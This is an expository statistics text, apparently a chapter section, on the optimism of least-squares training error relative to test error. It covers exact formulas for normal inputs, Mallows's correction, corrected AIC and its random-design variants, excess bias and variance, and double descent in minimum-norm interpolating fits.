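Mallows's correction, $2\sigma^2p/n$, is smaller than the optimism of least squares at new inputs because it is only the first term of a series for that optimism. When the inputs are normally distributed and the true function is linear, the series has a simple closed form, so we can calculate how large the omitted terms are.

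### Exact errors for normally distributed inputs

Suppose that $y=x^T\beta+\varepsilon$, that the inputs are normal with mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and that $p<n-1$. Least squares then reproduces the signal at the training inputs exactly, so the residuals contain only noise: $y-\hat y=(I-H)\varepsilon$. The matrix $I-H$ projects onto $n-p$ dimensions, which gives

$$\text{expected training error}=\sigma^2\Big(1-\frac pn\Big).$$

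A new response $y_0$ differs from its prediction by its own noise and by the error in the coefficients, $x_0^T(\hat\beta-\beta)$. For given training inputs, $\hat\beta$ has covariance matrix $\sigma^2(X^TX)^{-1}$. Averaging over the new input as well, we find that the expected test error is

$$\sigma^2+\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma\,\mathbb{E}[(X^TX)^{-1}]\big).$$

To find the trace, we can set $\Sigma=I$, because replacing $x$ with $\Sigma^{-1/2}x$ changes the coefficients but none of the predictions. Regress column $j$ of $X$ on the other $p-1$ columns. The $j$-th diagonal entry of $(X^TX)^{-1}$ is the reciprocal of the squared length of the residual. That residual is standard normal noise in $n-p+1$ dimensions, so its squared length has a chi-squared distribution with $n-p+1$ degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of a chi-squared variable with $k>2$ degrees of freedom has mean $1/(k-2)$,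 which is $1/(n-p-1)$ here. There are $p$ such entries, and therefore

$$\text{expected test error}=\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big),\qquad \text{optimism}=\sigma^2\Big(\frac pn+\frac{p}{n-p-1}\Big).$$

Rosset and Tibshirani derive the same optimism from the known mean of an inverse Wishart matrix. They note that Stein and Tukey obtained similar results in the 1960s under the stronger assumption that inputs and response are jointly normal.

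The training and test errors are no longer equally far from $\sigma^2$. With 100 observations and 50 parameters, the training error is $0.5\sigma^2$ below $\sigma^2$ and the test error is $1.02\sigma^2$ above it. As $p$ approaches $n$, the other columns can reproduce almost all of column $j$, which leaves very little for estimating its coefficient. The chi-squared variable has two degrees of freedom at $p=n-1$ and one at $p=n$. In both cases the mean of its reciprocal is infinite, so the expected test error is infinite too.

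### Two meanings of "second order"

An asymptotic expansion approximates a quantity by a sum of terms, each negligible compared with the one before it as another quantity goes to zero. Which terms are negligible depends on the quantity that goes to zero. If we stop after a fixed number of terms, the error is at most the order of the first term left out.

First keep $p$ fixed and let $n$ grow, so that the small quantity is $1/n$. Expanding $p/(n-p-1)$ as a geometric series gives

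$$\frac{\text{optimism}}{\sigma^2}=\frac{2p}{n}+\frac{p(p+1)}{n^2}+\frac{p(p+1)^2}{n^3}+\cdots$$

The first-order term is Mallows's correction, and the second-order term is $\sigma^2p(p+1)/n^2$. This is the setting of Akaike's and Takeuchi's derivations too.

Now let $p$ and $n$ grow together with the ratio $\gamma=p/n$ held constant. The second-order term tends to $\sigma^2\gamma^2$ and the next one to $\sigma^2\gamma^3$, so more data does not make any of them negligible. In this limit

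$$\frac{\text{optimism}}{\sigma^2}\;\to\;\gamma+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}=2\gamma+\gamma^2+\gamma^3+\cdots,$$

which is an expansion in $p/n$. Its second-order term is $\gamma^2$, and cutting it short works only if $p/n$ is itself small.

The table compares the exact optimism with the expansion in $1/n$ for $n=100$ and $\sigma^2=1$.

| $p$ | Training error | Test error | Exact optimism | First-order term | First- and second-order terms |
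|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1.112 | 0.212 | 0.20 | 0.211 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 2.020 | 1.520 | 1.00 | 1.255 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 11.0 | 10.9 | 1.80 | 2.619 |

At $p=10$ the second-order term removes nearly all of the first-order error, but at $p=90$ the first two terms together give less than a quarter of the optimism. After the second-order term, each term is $(p+1)/n$ times the one before, which is 0.11 at $p=10$ and 0.91 at $p=90$. To come within 1% of the exact value, we need terms up to second order at $p=10$, seventh order at $p=50$ and 48th order at $p=90$. At $p=n-1$ the ratio reaches 1, the series diverges and the true optimism is infinite, but a truncated series stays finite because it is a polynomial in $p$.

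A different expansion works well at $p=90$. It keeps the limit $\gamma+\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ whole, since the limit already contains every power of $p/n$, and expands only the remaining difference in $1/n$. The limit is 9.9, the first correction adds $\gamma/\big((1-\gamma)^2n\big)=0.9$, and the second adds 0.09, for a total of 10.89. The exact value is 10.9. Each correction is $1/(n-p)$ times the one before, so $n-p$ must be large, but $p/n$ need not be small.

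### The missing part is excess variance

Rosset and Tibshirani split random-X optimism into three parts:

$$\text{random-X optimism}=\text{fixed-X optimism}+\text{excess bias}+\text{excess variance}.$$

When the training inputs are fixed and only the noise varies, the bias at an input is the gap between the average prediction and the true function there, and the variance is the variance of the prediction. Excess bias is the mean squared bias at a new input minus the mean squared bias at the training inputs. Excess variance is the same difference for the variance. Rosset and Tibshirani proved that both are nonnegative for least squares, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

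If the true function is linear, least squares has no bias at any input, so the excess bias is zero. The variance averages $\sigma^2p/n$ at the training inputs and $\sigma^2p/(n-p-1)$ at new ones. The difference,

$$\text{excess variance}=\frac{\sigma^2p(p+1)}{n(n-p-1)},$$

is everything that Mallows's correction leaves out. In the table it amounts to 0.012, 0.520 and 9.1.

The second-order term of this expression has a direct interpretation. Set $\Sigma=I$ again and write the sample covariance matrix of the inputs as $X^TX/n=I+E$, where $E$ is its random departure from the true covariance. The test error depends on the inverse,

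$$(I+E)^{-1}=I-E+E^2-\cdots$$

The linear term averages to zero, so the first effect of $E$ comes from its square. The expected trace of $E^2$ is the sum of the variances of the entries of $E$. The $p(p-1)$ off-diagonal entries each have variance $1/n$ and the $p$ diagonal entries each have variance $2/n$, so the sum is $p(p+1)/n$. Multiplying this by $\sigma^2/n$ gives the second-order term. In some directions, the training inputs happen to vary less than inputs in the population, so the coefficients there are poorly determined. New inputs lie far out in those directions more often than the training inputs do.

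The departure $E$ is not small when $p$ is close to $n$. For large samples with $p=0.9n$, the smallest eigenvalue of the sample covariance matrix is about 0.0026, whereas the true value is 1. The reciprocal of the sample eigenvalue is about 380, which the first few terms of an expansion in powers of $E$ cannot approximate.

Rosset and Tibshirani proved that the excess variance tends to $\sigma^2\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ even when the inputs are not normal, provided they are linear mixtures of $p$ independent variables with a common distribution, mean zero and unit variance. They also simulated 100 observations of 50 strongly correlated inputs. The formula for normal inputs remained very accurate when each input had a uniform distribution, but the excess variance was well above the formula's value when each input had a heavy-tailed $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. Mixing independent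 variables tends to average out heavy tails, so the theorem does not cover inputs that combine heavy tails with complex dependence.

Adding the excess variance to Mallows's estimate gives a criterion that Rosset and Tibshirani call RCp. It is unbiased for the test error if the inputs are normal and the true function is linear, but it requires the noise variance. Substituting the usual estimate $\mathrm{RSS}/(n-p)$ gives

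$$\frac{\mathrm{RSS}}{n-p}\cdot\frac{n-1}{n-p-1},$$

a criterion known since the 1960s as $S_p$. It is still unbiased but much noisier. By Rosset and Tibshirani's large-sample approximation, its variance is $1/(1-\gamma)^4$ times that of RCp, which is a factor of 16 when $p=n/2$.

### Corrected AIC has a similar factor with another cause

In 1989 Clifford Hurvich and Chih-Ling Tsai published a small-sample version of Akaike's criterion for linear regression with normal noise, now called corrected AIC (AICc). Its penalty also grows without limit as $p$ approaches $n$, but this growth comes from estimating the noise variance. AICc applies to fresh responses at the training inputs, where least squares has no excess variance.

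Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff (2020), in *Selection of Regression Models under Linear Restrictions for Fixed and Random Designs*, set out the derivation. The loss is minus twice the total log-likelihood, and the model estimates the noise variance by $\hat\sigma^2=\mathrm{RSS}/n$. On the training data the loss is $n\log(2\pi\hat\sigma^2)+n$. On fresh responses at the same inputs its expected value, for a given fitted model, is

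$$n\log(2\pi\hat\sigma^2)+\frac{n\sigma^2+\|X(\hat\beta-\beta)\|^2}{\hat\sigma^2}.$$

If the model is correct, the numerator has mean $\sigma^2(n+p)$ and is independent of $\hat\sigma^2$. Since $n\hat\sigma^2/\sigma^2$ is chi-squared with $n-p$ degrees of freedom, $1/\hat\sigma^2$ has mean $n/\big((n-p-2)\sigma^2\big)$. Subtracting the training loss gives the optimism,

$$\frac{n(n+p)}{n-p-2}-n=2(p+1)\cdot\frac{n}{n-p-2}.$$

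Akaike's penalty is $2(p+1)$, which counts the $p$ coefficients and the noise variance. AICc multiplies this penalty by $n/(n-p-2)$. *Corrected Akaike information criterion* (Soch, 2022) gives the more common form, which adds $(2k^2+2k)/(n-k-1)$ to AIC, where $k$ is the number of parameters. The two forms are equal when $k=p+1$.

The mean of a reciprocal chi-squared variable therefore appears in both corrections. In the test error of least squares, a small chi-squared value means a badly determined coefficient. In AICc, it means that $\hat\sigma^2$ is too low, so the fitted model assigns very low probability to ordinary new responses. If we knew the noise variance, the factor would disappear from AICc, and $2p$ would be the exact optimism of the log-likelihood at fixed inputs.

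For new inputs we need both corrections. Tian and colleagues' criterion for this case, RAICc, adds

$$\frac{n\,p(p+1)}{(n-p-1)(n-p-2)}$$

to AICc when the inputs are normal. This is the excess variance, summed over $n$ observations and divided by $\sigma^2$, times the same factor $n/(n-p-2)$. For 100 observations and 50 coefficients, the penalty is 102 in AIC, 212.5 in AICc and 320.9 in RAICc.

DelSole and Tippett (2021), in *Correcting the corrected AIC*, derived nearly the same criterion for models with an intercept and repeated one of Hurvich and Tsai's experiments with random inputs. The experiment used ten observations and seven nested models, and the true model had three coefficients. Over 10,000 simulated samples, AIC chose a model that was too large 67% of the time and AICc did so 3% of the time, while their criterion almost never did.

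A more accurate estimate of test error does not always lead to a better choice of model. Tian and colleagues simulated nested models with up to $n-1$ inputs. When RCp used the noise variance estimated from the largest model, it chose far too many inputs, because that model leaves only one degree of freedom for the estimate. AICc chose better-predicting models than this version of RCp or $S_p$, even though it does not account for the inputs being random. They attribute AICc's advantage over $S_p$ to its use of the logarithm of the RSS, which fluctuates less than the RSS in models that overfit.

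The derivation of AICc assumes linear regression with normal noise. Li (2026), in *An Entropy-based Coefficient of Determination with Adjustment of Optimization Bias*, extends the division by $n-p$ to other likelihoods. Li exponentiates twice the average negative log-likelihood, which gives a quantity proportional to the RSS in normal regression, and divides the result by $n-p$. To measure prediction on new data, Li squares the complexity penalty. These adjustments rely on large-sample approximations, so unlike AICc, they are not exact.

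### When the true function is not linear

The excess variance is a second-order effect in $1/n$. Excess bias, which is present when a linear model cannot represent the true function, already matters at first order. Let $\beta^*$ be the coefficients of the best linear predictor and $m(x)=f(x)-x^T\beta^*$ its misfit. Separating the misfit from the noise in Luo and Zhu's expansion for fixed $p$ gives

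$$\text{optimism}=\frac{2\sigma^2p}{n}+\frac2n\,\mathbb{E}\big[m(x)^2\,x^T\Sigma^{-1}x\big]+O(n^{-3/2}).$$

The first term is the fixed-X optimism, from which misfit cancels. The second is therefore the leading part of the excess bias.

An example from Luo and Zhu shows how large the effect of misfit can be. Suppose the true function is $\max(0,x)$, the single input is standard normal, and we fit a straight line through the origin. The best slope is 1/2, which leaves a misfit of $|x|/2$. Its mean square is 1/4, but weighting by $x^2$ raises this to $\mathbb{E}[x^4]/4=3/4$, because the line fits worst at the extreme inputs that influence it most. With noise variance 0.1, the optimism is about $1.7/n$, while Mallows's correction is $0.2/n$. Both shrink at the same rate, so the optimism remains 8.5 times the correction in large samples. Adding terms in $1/n^2$ cannot fix this, but Takeuchi's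 correction can, because its gradient variance includes the misfit.

This expansion assumes that the sample covariance matrix is within order $1/\sqrt n$ of the true one, which fails when $p$ grows in proportion to $n$. Takahashi (2025), in *Variational Gaussian Approximation in Replica Analysis of Parametric Models*, studied that case with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random datasets. For $p<n$, and for inputs with independent components and equal length, the approximate optimism is

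$$\omega^2\Big(\frac pn+\frac p{n-p}\Big),$$

where $\omega^2$ is the mean squared error of the best linear predictor, noise included. This is almost the exact formula for a correct model, with misfit counted as extra noise.

The two results are compatible. When all inputs have equal length and $\Sigma$ is proportional to the identity, the weight $x^T\Sigma^{-1}x$ equals $p$ for every input, so no misfit gets extra weight. For normal inputs the weight has mean $p$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{2p}$. The relative spread falls from 141% at $p = 1$ to 14% at $p = 100$, so misfit usually acts more like plain noise as $p$ grows. Takahashi also solved a version of the equations that allows for correlated inputs and used it to predict the training and test error of a model that estimates the release years of 515,345 songs from 90 audio features. The predictions were close to the measured values.

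Misfit also affects the criteria for new inputs. RCp omits excess bias and did very poorly in Rosset and Tibshirani's simulations with a nonlinear true function. $S_p$ did reasonably well because it estimates the noise variance from the residuals, which misfit enlarges. This amounts to assuming that the squared bias at new inputs is $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ times the squared bias at the training inputs, or four times as large when $p=n/2$. Rosset and Tibshirani see no general reason for this ratio to hold, but it does if the misfit comes from omitted inputs that are independent of the included ones, since the omitted part then behaves exactly like noise.

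### Losses that are not quadratic

Squared error is exactly quadratic in the coefficients. For other losses, such as that of logistic regression, Akaike's and Takeuchi's derivations replace the loss near its minimum with a quadratic, and the error of this step also grows with $p$. The best-understood case is a related calculation, the Laplace approximation of an integral

$$\int_{\mathbb{R}^p}e^{-nz(\theta)}\,d\theta,$$

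where $z$ is an average loss with a single minimum. Bayesian statisticians use such integrals to average over parameter values. The approximation replaces $z$ with its quadratic expansion at the minimum, and the full Laplace expansion adds correction terms in $1/n,1/n^2,\dots$, whose coefficients depend on the higher derivatives of $z$.

These coefficients are constants when $p$ is fixed, but they can grow with $p$. Earlier researchers doubted that a useful general theorem was possible for growing $p$. Katsevich (2024), in *The Laplace asymptotic expansion in high dimensions*, proved that if the derivatives of $z$ near the minimum do not grow too fast with $p$, the $k$-th correction is at most a constant times $(p^2/n)^k$. The truncation error has a bound of the same form. Earlier results had required $p^3$ to be small compared with $n$.

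The square in $p^2/n$ is easy to see for a loss such as $z(\theta)=\|\theta\|^2/2+\|\theta\|^4$. The quadratic part gives each coordinate of $\theta$ variance $1/n$, so $\|\theta\|^2$ is about $p/n$. The quartic part of the exponent is then about $n(p/n)^2=p^2/n$. Katsevich showed that the $k$-th correction for a quartic loss is of order $(p^2/n)^k$, so the bound cannot be improved in general. For logistic regression with random inputs, the corrections stay within such bounds with high probability.

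This condition looks much stricter than the one for least squares, whose series needs only $p/n$ to be small. Part of the difference is a matter of scale. Multiplying the optimism of least squares by $n/\sigma^2$ puts it on the scale of minus twice the total log-likelihood, where it becomes

$$2p+\frac{p(p+1)}{n}+\cdots$$

With 100 parameters and 10,000 observations, these terms are 200 and 1.01. The second is only half a percent of the first, so it hardly matters for estimating the gap between training and test error. But it is about half the penalty AIC adds for each additional parameter, and it is negligible relative to that penalty only when $p^2$ is small compared with $n$.

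Akaike's parameter count was about six too low in Efron's logistic regression for transplant recipients, where $p/n$ was small but $p^2/n$ was 1.4. Katsevich's theorem gives a reason to distrust a first-order correction at that sample size, but it doesn't predict the size of the error because it concerns integrals, not optimism.

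## Test error once the model fits its training data exactly

Mallows's correction is too small when $p$ is close to $n$. Past the interpolation threshold, the correction no longer depends on $p$, although the test error still does. For normally distributed inputs, we can again calculate the test error exactly. Its series expansion is now in powers of $n/p$, and the leading term does not go to zero.

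### Degrees of freedom stop at n

We found earlier that the covariance between each response and its fitted value is $\sigma^2$ in an interpolating model. These covariances sum to $n\sigma^2$, so the model has $n$ degrees of freedom, however many parameters it has. Its training error is zero, so Mallows's estimate of test error is $2\sigma^2$ for every interpolating model, whatever its actual test error.

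If we don't know the noise variance $\sigma^2$, we can't compute a correction that depends on it, because the usual estimate of $\sigma^2$ becomes zero divided by zero when the model fits its training data exactly. Akaike's criterion with an estimated variance contains the term $n\log(\mathrm{RSS}/n)$, where RSS is the residual sum of squares. This term is minus infinity for every interpolating model, so the criterion is too, whatever finite penalty we add.

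Models that fit the same training data exactly can have different test errors. With a single input on an interval, a smooth true function and closely spaced training inputs, predicting each new response by the nearest training response gives a test error of $2\sigma^2$, because the prediction carries the full noise of that one response. Joining neighbouring points by straight lines also fits the data exactly, but it gives a lower test error. For a new input a fraction $z$ of the way between two training inputs, the prediction weights their responses by $1-z$ and $z$, so its variance is $\sigma^2[(1-z)^2+z^2]$. Averaged over $z$, this is $2\sigma^2/3$, and the test error is about $1.67\sigma^2$.

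Bo Luan, Yoonkyung Lee and Yunzhang Zhu compared several rules that fit the training data exactly in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*. All of these rules have exactly $n$ degrees of freedom. Their results imply that a degree-11 polynomial spline passing through 21 equally spaced points has a test error of $3.24\sigma^2$ from noise alone.

Good interpolating models can also be rare. *How abundant are good interpolators?* studies a high-dimensional setting with a constant signal-to-noise ratio and proves that all but an exponentially small fraction of interpolating models have performance close to a typical value. Interpolating models that perform as well as two standard efficient algorithms are exceedingly rare. This seems to conflict with an earlier heuristic analysis by Theisen, Klusowski and Mahoney, who concluded that good classifiers are abundant among interpolating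 models.

### The test error of the minimum-norm fit

Suppose the true function is linear, the $p$ inputs are independent standard normal variables, and $p\ge n+2$. The true coefficient vector $\beta$ has squared length $b^2$, which is also the variance of $x^T\beta$. Minimum-norm least squares gives $\hat\beta=X^T(XX^T)^{-1}y$. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, derived the exact test error of this solution by splitting the error in the coefficients into two perpendicular parts.

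Let $\Pi=X^T(XX^T)^{-1}X$, the matrix that projects onto the space spanned by the $n$ training input vectors. Substituting $y=X\beta+\varepsilon$ gives

$$\hat\beta-\beta=-(I-\Pi)\beta+X^T(XX^T)^{-1}\varepsilon.$$

The first part is perpendicular to every training input and the second lies in the span of those inputs, so the squared lengths of the two parts add. Because the inputs are standard normal, the test error is $\sigma^2$ plus the expected squared length of $\hat\beta-\beta$.

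The first part is the portion of the signal outside the span of the training inputs. This span is a random $n$-dimensional subspace of $p$-dimensional space, with no preferred direction. On average, it captures a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the expected squared length of the signal outside it is $b^2(1-n/p)$.

The second part comes from fitting the noise. Its expected squared length is $\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathbb{E}[(XX^T)^{-1}]$. The argument we used below the threshold works here with rows in place of columns. The $i$-th diagonal entry of $(XX^T)^{-1}$ is the reciprocal of the squared length of $x_i$ after we remove its projection onto the other $n-1$ input vectors. What remains is standard normal noise in $p-n+1$ dimensions, so the reciprocal has mean $1/(p-n-1)$. There are $n$ such entries, which gives

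$$\text{expected test error}=\sigma^2+b^2\Big(1-\frac np\Big)+\frac{\sigma^2n}{p-n-1}.$$

The last term is infinite at $p=n$ and $p=n+1$. Ordinary least squares already had infinite expected error at $p=n-1$, so the expected error is infinite at three consecutive model sizes. A model fitted to any single sample still has a finite test error. Belkin and colleagues proved that this error is close to its expected value with high probability when $n$ and $p$ are large and their ratio is not near 1.

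The table gives the two parts for $n=100$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $b^2=0.25$. Each row is a separate problem with a different number of inputs but the same total signal.

| $p$ | Missed signal | Fitted noise | Test error | Mallows's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.023 | 11.11 | 12.13 | 2 |
| 300 | 0.167 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 1000 | 0.225 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2 |

Mallows's estimate is too low by about 10 at $p=110$ and too high by 0.33 and 0.66 in the other two rows. It crosses the true value between $p=216$ and $p=217$.

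The noise term is large at $p=110$ because the other 99 input vectors leave only 11 dimensions free for the hundredth. To fit that observation's noise without changing the other fitted values, the coefficients must change along the part of its input vector that lies in those 11 dimensions. This part is short, so the change must be large. At $p=1000$ there are 901 free dimensions, so this part is longer and a small change is enough.

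The excess bias and excess variance of Rosset and Tibshirani explain the change of sign. At the training inputs, the minimum-norm fit has zero bias and a variance of $\sigma^2$, because it fits the noise exactly. At new inputs, the squared bias is $b^2(1-n/p)$ and the variance is $\sigma^2n/(p-n-1)$. The excess variance, which is the variance at new inputs minus the variance at the training inputs, is therefore negative when $p>2n+1$, whereas it is never negative for ordinary least squares.

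At $p=300$, fitting the data exactly adds more to the test error than choosing the minimum-norm solution does. Of all coefficient vectors that fit exactly, the closest to the true $\beta$ is $\beta+X^T(XX^T)^{-1}\varepsilon$. We would need to know $\beta$ to find it, and its test error would still be $\sigma^2+\sigma^2n/(p-n-1)$, which is 1.50 here. With these inputs, any exact fit therefore adds at least 0.50 to the noise variance $\sigma^2$, and choosing the shortest vector adds only 0.17 more.

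### The series in n/p

For large models, we can expand the noise term as a geometric series. The test error becomes

$$\sigma^2+b^2+(\sigma^2-b^2)\frac np+\sigma^2\frac{n(n+1)}{p^2}+\sigma^2\frac{n(n+1)^2}{p^3}+\cdots$$

At $p=300$, the first-order approximation is 1.50 and the second-order one is 1.61, while the exact value is 1.67. At $p=1000$, the second-order approximation is correct to about 0.001. But at $p=110$ it gives only 2.77 instead of 12.13, because the omitted terms shrink slowly, each being $(n+1)/p=0.92$ times the one before. Near the threshold, it is again better to keep the large-sample limit of the noise term, $n/(p-n)$, whole and expand only the remainder in powers of $1/(p-n)$. At $p=110$ this gives $10+1+0.1+\cdots$, which quickly approaches the exact noise term of 11.11.

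The leading term, $\sigma^2+b^2$, is the test error of a model that always predicts zero. In high dimensions, a new input vector is nearly perpendicular to every training input. The fitted model still matches the training data exactly, but its predictions at new inputs shrink towards zero as $p$ grows. Since the training error stays at zero, the gap between training and test error tends to $\sigma^2+b^2$, and adding parameters does not remove it.

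The first-order term combines two opposing effects. The fit recovers a fraction $n/p$ of the squared length of $\beta$, which lowers the test error by $b^2n/p$. Fitting the noise raises the test error by $\sigma^2n/p$.

The second-order term comes entirely from noise, because the average fraction of the signal captured is exactly $n/p$. If the training input vectors were perpendicular and each had squared length $p$, then $XX^T/p$ would be the identity and the noise term would be $\sigma^2n/p$. The departure of $XX^T/p$ from the identity averages to zero, but its square raises the expected trace of the inverse. The expected trace of that square is $n(n+1)/p$, by the same calculation as for ordinary least squares with $n$ and $p$ exchanged.

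All three models in the table are worse than predicting zero, which has a test error of 1.25. The minimum-norm fit beats zero only if

$$\frac{b^2}{\sigma^2}>\frac p{p-n-1},$$

and the right side is always above 1, so no number of inputs would help when $b^2=0.25$. With $b^2=4$, the test error has a minimum of about 4.01 at $p=202$, while predicting zero gives 5. A test error that falls as a model grows is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned much. In the table, the fall from 12.13 to 1.34 is mostly the noise fit becoming less harmful.

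### Double descent

As the number of parameters $p$ grows, the test error often falls, rises to a peak near $p=n$ and then falls again. Belkin, Hsu, Siyuan Ma and Soumik Mandal named this shape "double descent" in 2019, but the peak was known much earlier. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), Manfred Opper and colleagues gave early theoretical results, and Robert Duin was the first to show similar curves on real data, with error plotted against the number of inputs.

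Some of this early work varied the amount of data instead of the size of the model. The formula above gives the same peak when only the sample size changes. With $p=300$ and $b^2=0.25$, increasing the sample from 100 to 250 observations raises the expected test error from 1.67 to 6.14.

A curve for one dataset needs one more ingredient, because the smaller models must leave some inputs out. Belkin and colleagues allowed for $D$ inputs in total, of which the model uses $p$. With independent inputs, the omitted signal acts exactly like extra noise. If $b_{\text{in}}^2$ and $b_{\text{out}}^2$ are the squared lengths of the included and omitted coefficients, the test error for $p\ge n+2$ is

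$$b_{\text{in}}^2\Big(1-\frac np\Big)+(\sigma^2+b_{\text{out}}^2)\Big(1+\frac n{p-n-1}\Big).$$

Adding inputs now has another benefit, because the fit can partly recover signal that it treated as noise when those inputs were left out.

Belkin and colleagues give an example with $n = 40$ observations of $D = 100$ inputs, a total signal $b^2$ of 1 and a noise variance $\sigma^2$ of 0.04. When the model adds inputs in random order, the formulas give a test error of 1.04 with no inputs, 25.7 with 38, 25.4 with 42 and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is best. Test error has no first descent here because below the threshold each added input does more harm than good. Belkin and colleagues proved that using every input is best under random ordering when $b^2/\sigma^2$ exceeds $D/(D-n-1)$. In this example the ratio is 25, and it only needs to exceed 1.7.

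The order in which the model adds inputs strongly affects its test error. If the squared coefficients are proportional to $1/j^2$ and the model adds the inputs with the largest coefficients first, test error reaches its minimum of about 0.12 at 14 inputs, less than a fifth of the error with all 100. Belkin and colleagues call this selection "prescient" because it requires knowing in advance which inputs matter. In their example, an overparameterised model has lower test error than a smaller one only when many inputs are weakly useful and we can't tell which ones to keep.

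The peak can occur even when the responses have no noise. In a second model, Belkin and colleagues sampled a noise-free function at random points on a circle and fitted a random subset of its Fourier components. The expected error is again infinite around $p=n$, because the omitted components act as noise. *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026) extends the calculation to noisy responses.

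In *Memorizing without overfitting*, Rocks and Mehta (2020) worked out how bias and variance behave on either side of the peak. In linear regression, the variance diverges at the threshold and then falls, while the bias rises. This bias exists even when the model is correctly specified, because $n$ training inputs cannot span all $p$ directions.

Rocks and Mehta define bias by averaging over the training inputs as well as the noise. The average fitted coefficient vector is then $(n/p)\beta$, so the squared bias is $b^2(1-n/p)^2$, and the rest of the missed signal counts as variance. At $p=300$ in our example, the 0.167 of missed signal splits into 0.111 of squared bias and 0.056 of variance. If we hold the training inputs fixed, all 0.167 is squared bias. Rocks and Mehta attribute much of the disagreement in the literature about bias in overparameterised models to such differences in definition.

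### An interpolating model that predicts almost perfectly

With independent inputs of equal variance, a large $p$ means that fitted noise adds almost nothing to the test error, but the fit also misses nearly all of the signal. Some interpolating models, which Patil and colleagues call generalising interpolators, avoid this problem, and their test error tends to $\sigma^2$ as $n$ grows. They are the hardest case for any correction based on fixed-X error, which stays at $2\sigma^2$.

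We can build one from the ten measurements of an unknown quantity $\mu$. Give the model a constant input equal to 1, plus a very large number $m$ of irrelevant inputs, each an independent normal variable with mean zero and variance $\lambda/m$. Each observation's vector of irrelevant inputs has squared length close to $\lambda$, and the vectors of different observations are almost perpendicular. The matrix $XX^T$ is therefore close to $\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^T+\lambda I$, where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of $n$ ones. At a new input, the minimum-norm prediction approaches

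$$\mathbf 1^T(\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^T+\lambda I)^{-1}y=\frac{n}{n+\lambda}\,\bar y .$$

This is the ridge estimate of the mean, which minimises the sum of squared errors plus $\lambda$ times the squared coefficient. The model still fits every measurement exactly, because the irrelevant inputs fit the difference between each measurement and the ridge estimate. They contribute almost nothing away from the training points, so the fitted function is nearly constant except for a narrow spike at each one.

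With $n=10$ measurements, $\mu=2$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the test error is 1.116, barely above the ordinary mean's 1.1. With $n=100$, it is 1.010. Mallows's estimate is 2 in both cases, about twice the test error, and more data does not bring it closer.

This works because the inputs have unequal variances. The signal lies in one high-variance direction, and the noise goes into many directions with tiny variances. In *Shrinkage to Infinity*, Freeman (2025) studied minimum-norm fits with strongly unequal input variances and a ratio $p/n$ that grows without limit. When the true coefficients line up well enough with the high-variance directions, the minimum-norm fit shrinks the signal too much, and multiplying all the fitted coefficients by a constant greater than 1 lowers the test error.

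The measurements show the same effect. With $n=10$ and $\lambda=10$, the prediction at new inputs is $\bar y/2$ and the test error is 2.025. Doubling every coefficient restores the prediction to $\bar y$ and lowers the test error to 1.1. The doubled model also predicts $2y_i$ at each training input, which raises its training error to about 5. The proof that fitting makes training error optimistic doesn't apply here, because the doubled model no longer minimises the training error.

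When the inputs have equal variance, the opposite adjustment is needed. In the example with $p=300$ and $b^2=0.25$, the best multiplier is 0.14, which lowers the test error from 1.67 to 1.24. The isotropic formula is therefore unreliable for data whose inputs have very unequal variances.

### Degrees of freedom for new inputs

Patil and colleagues extended degrees of freedom to random-X error by reinterpreting the classical definition. Least squares with $d$ parameters has a fixed-X optimism of $2\sigma^2d/n$, so the degrees of freedom of any other rule are the number of parameters at which least squares has the same fixed-X optimism. Patil and colleagues kept this comparison but replaced fixed-X optimism with random-X optimism.

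Their reference is least squares on a correct linear model with normal inputs, whose optimism we found earlier. If $x$ is the random-X optimism of some fitted model divided by $\sigma^2$, its random-X degrees of freedom are the number $d$ between 0 and $n-1$ that solves

$$x=\frac dn+\frac d{n-d-1}.$$

Multiplying out gives a quadratic equation,

$$d^2-(2n-1+nx)\,d+n(n-1)x=0,$$

and $d$ is its smaller root. For large $n$ it simplifies to

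$$\frac dn\approx1+\frac x2-\sqrt{1+\frac{x^2}4}.$$

When $x$ is small, $d$ is about $x/2$, as in the classical definition. When $x$ is large, $d$ levels off below $n$, because the optimism of least squares becomes infinite at $n-1$ parameters. $d$ need not be a whole number.

The measure has two versions. The "emergent" version uses the optimism on the actual data, which includes any error from signal that the model misses. The "intrinsic" version uses the optimism when the responses are replaced with pure noise, so it reflects only the model's tendency to fit noise. For linear rules, the two optimisms differ by the excess bias, so the emergent value is at least as large as the intrinsic one for ridge regression and minimum-norm least squares.

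Luan and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure for linear rules only. Let $h_0$ be the vector of weights that a rule gives the training responses when it predicts at a new input $x_0$. For an interpolating rule, their degrees of freedom are

$$\frac n2+\frac n2\,\mathbb{E}\|h_0\|^2,$$

which is $n/2$ times the pure-noise optimism divided by $\sigma^2$. They therefore kept the classical proportionality between optimism and degrees of freedom, which Patil and colleagues replaced with the quadratic. For minimum-norm least squares with independent standard normal inputs, the average is $n(p-1)/[2(p-n-1)]$.

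The next table applies the measures to the three minimum-norm fits with $n=100$ and adds the limit for infinitely many inputs.

| $p$ | Classical | Patil and colleagues, pure noise | Patil and colleagues, with signal | Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 91 | 91 | 606 |
| 300 | 100 | 50 | 53 | 75 |
| 1000 | 100 | 41 | 46 | 56 |
| limit | 100 | 38 | 44 | 50 |

Both newer measures give different values for the three models and fall as $p$ grows. Luan and colleagues proved that their measure never increases when we add an input past the threshold, provided the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For correlated inputs, they drew 10,000 random correlation matrices, with 20 observations and up to 100 inputs. Adding an input lowered the measure or left it unchanged in 98.4% of steps.

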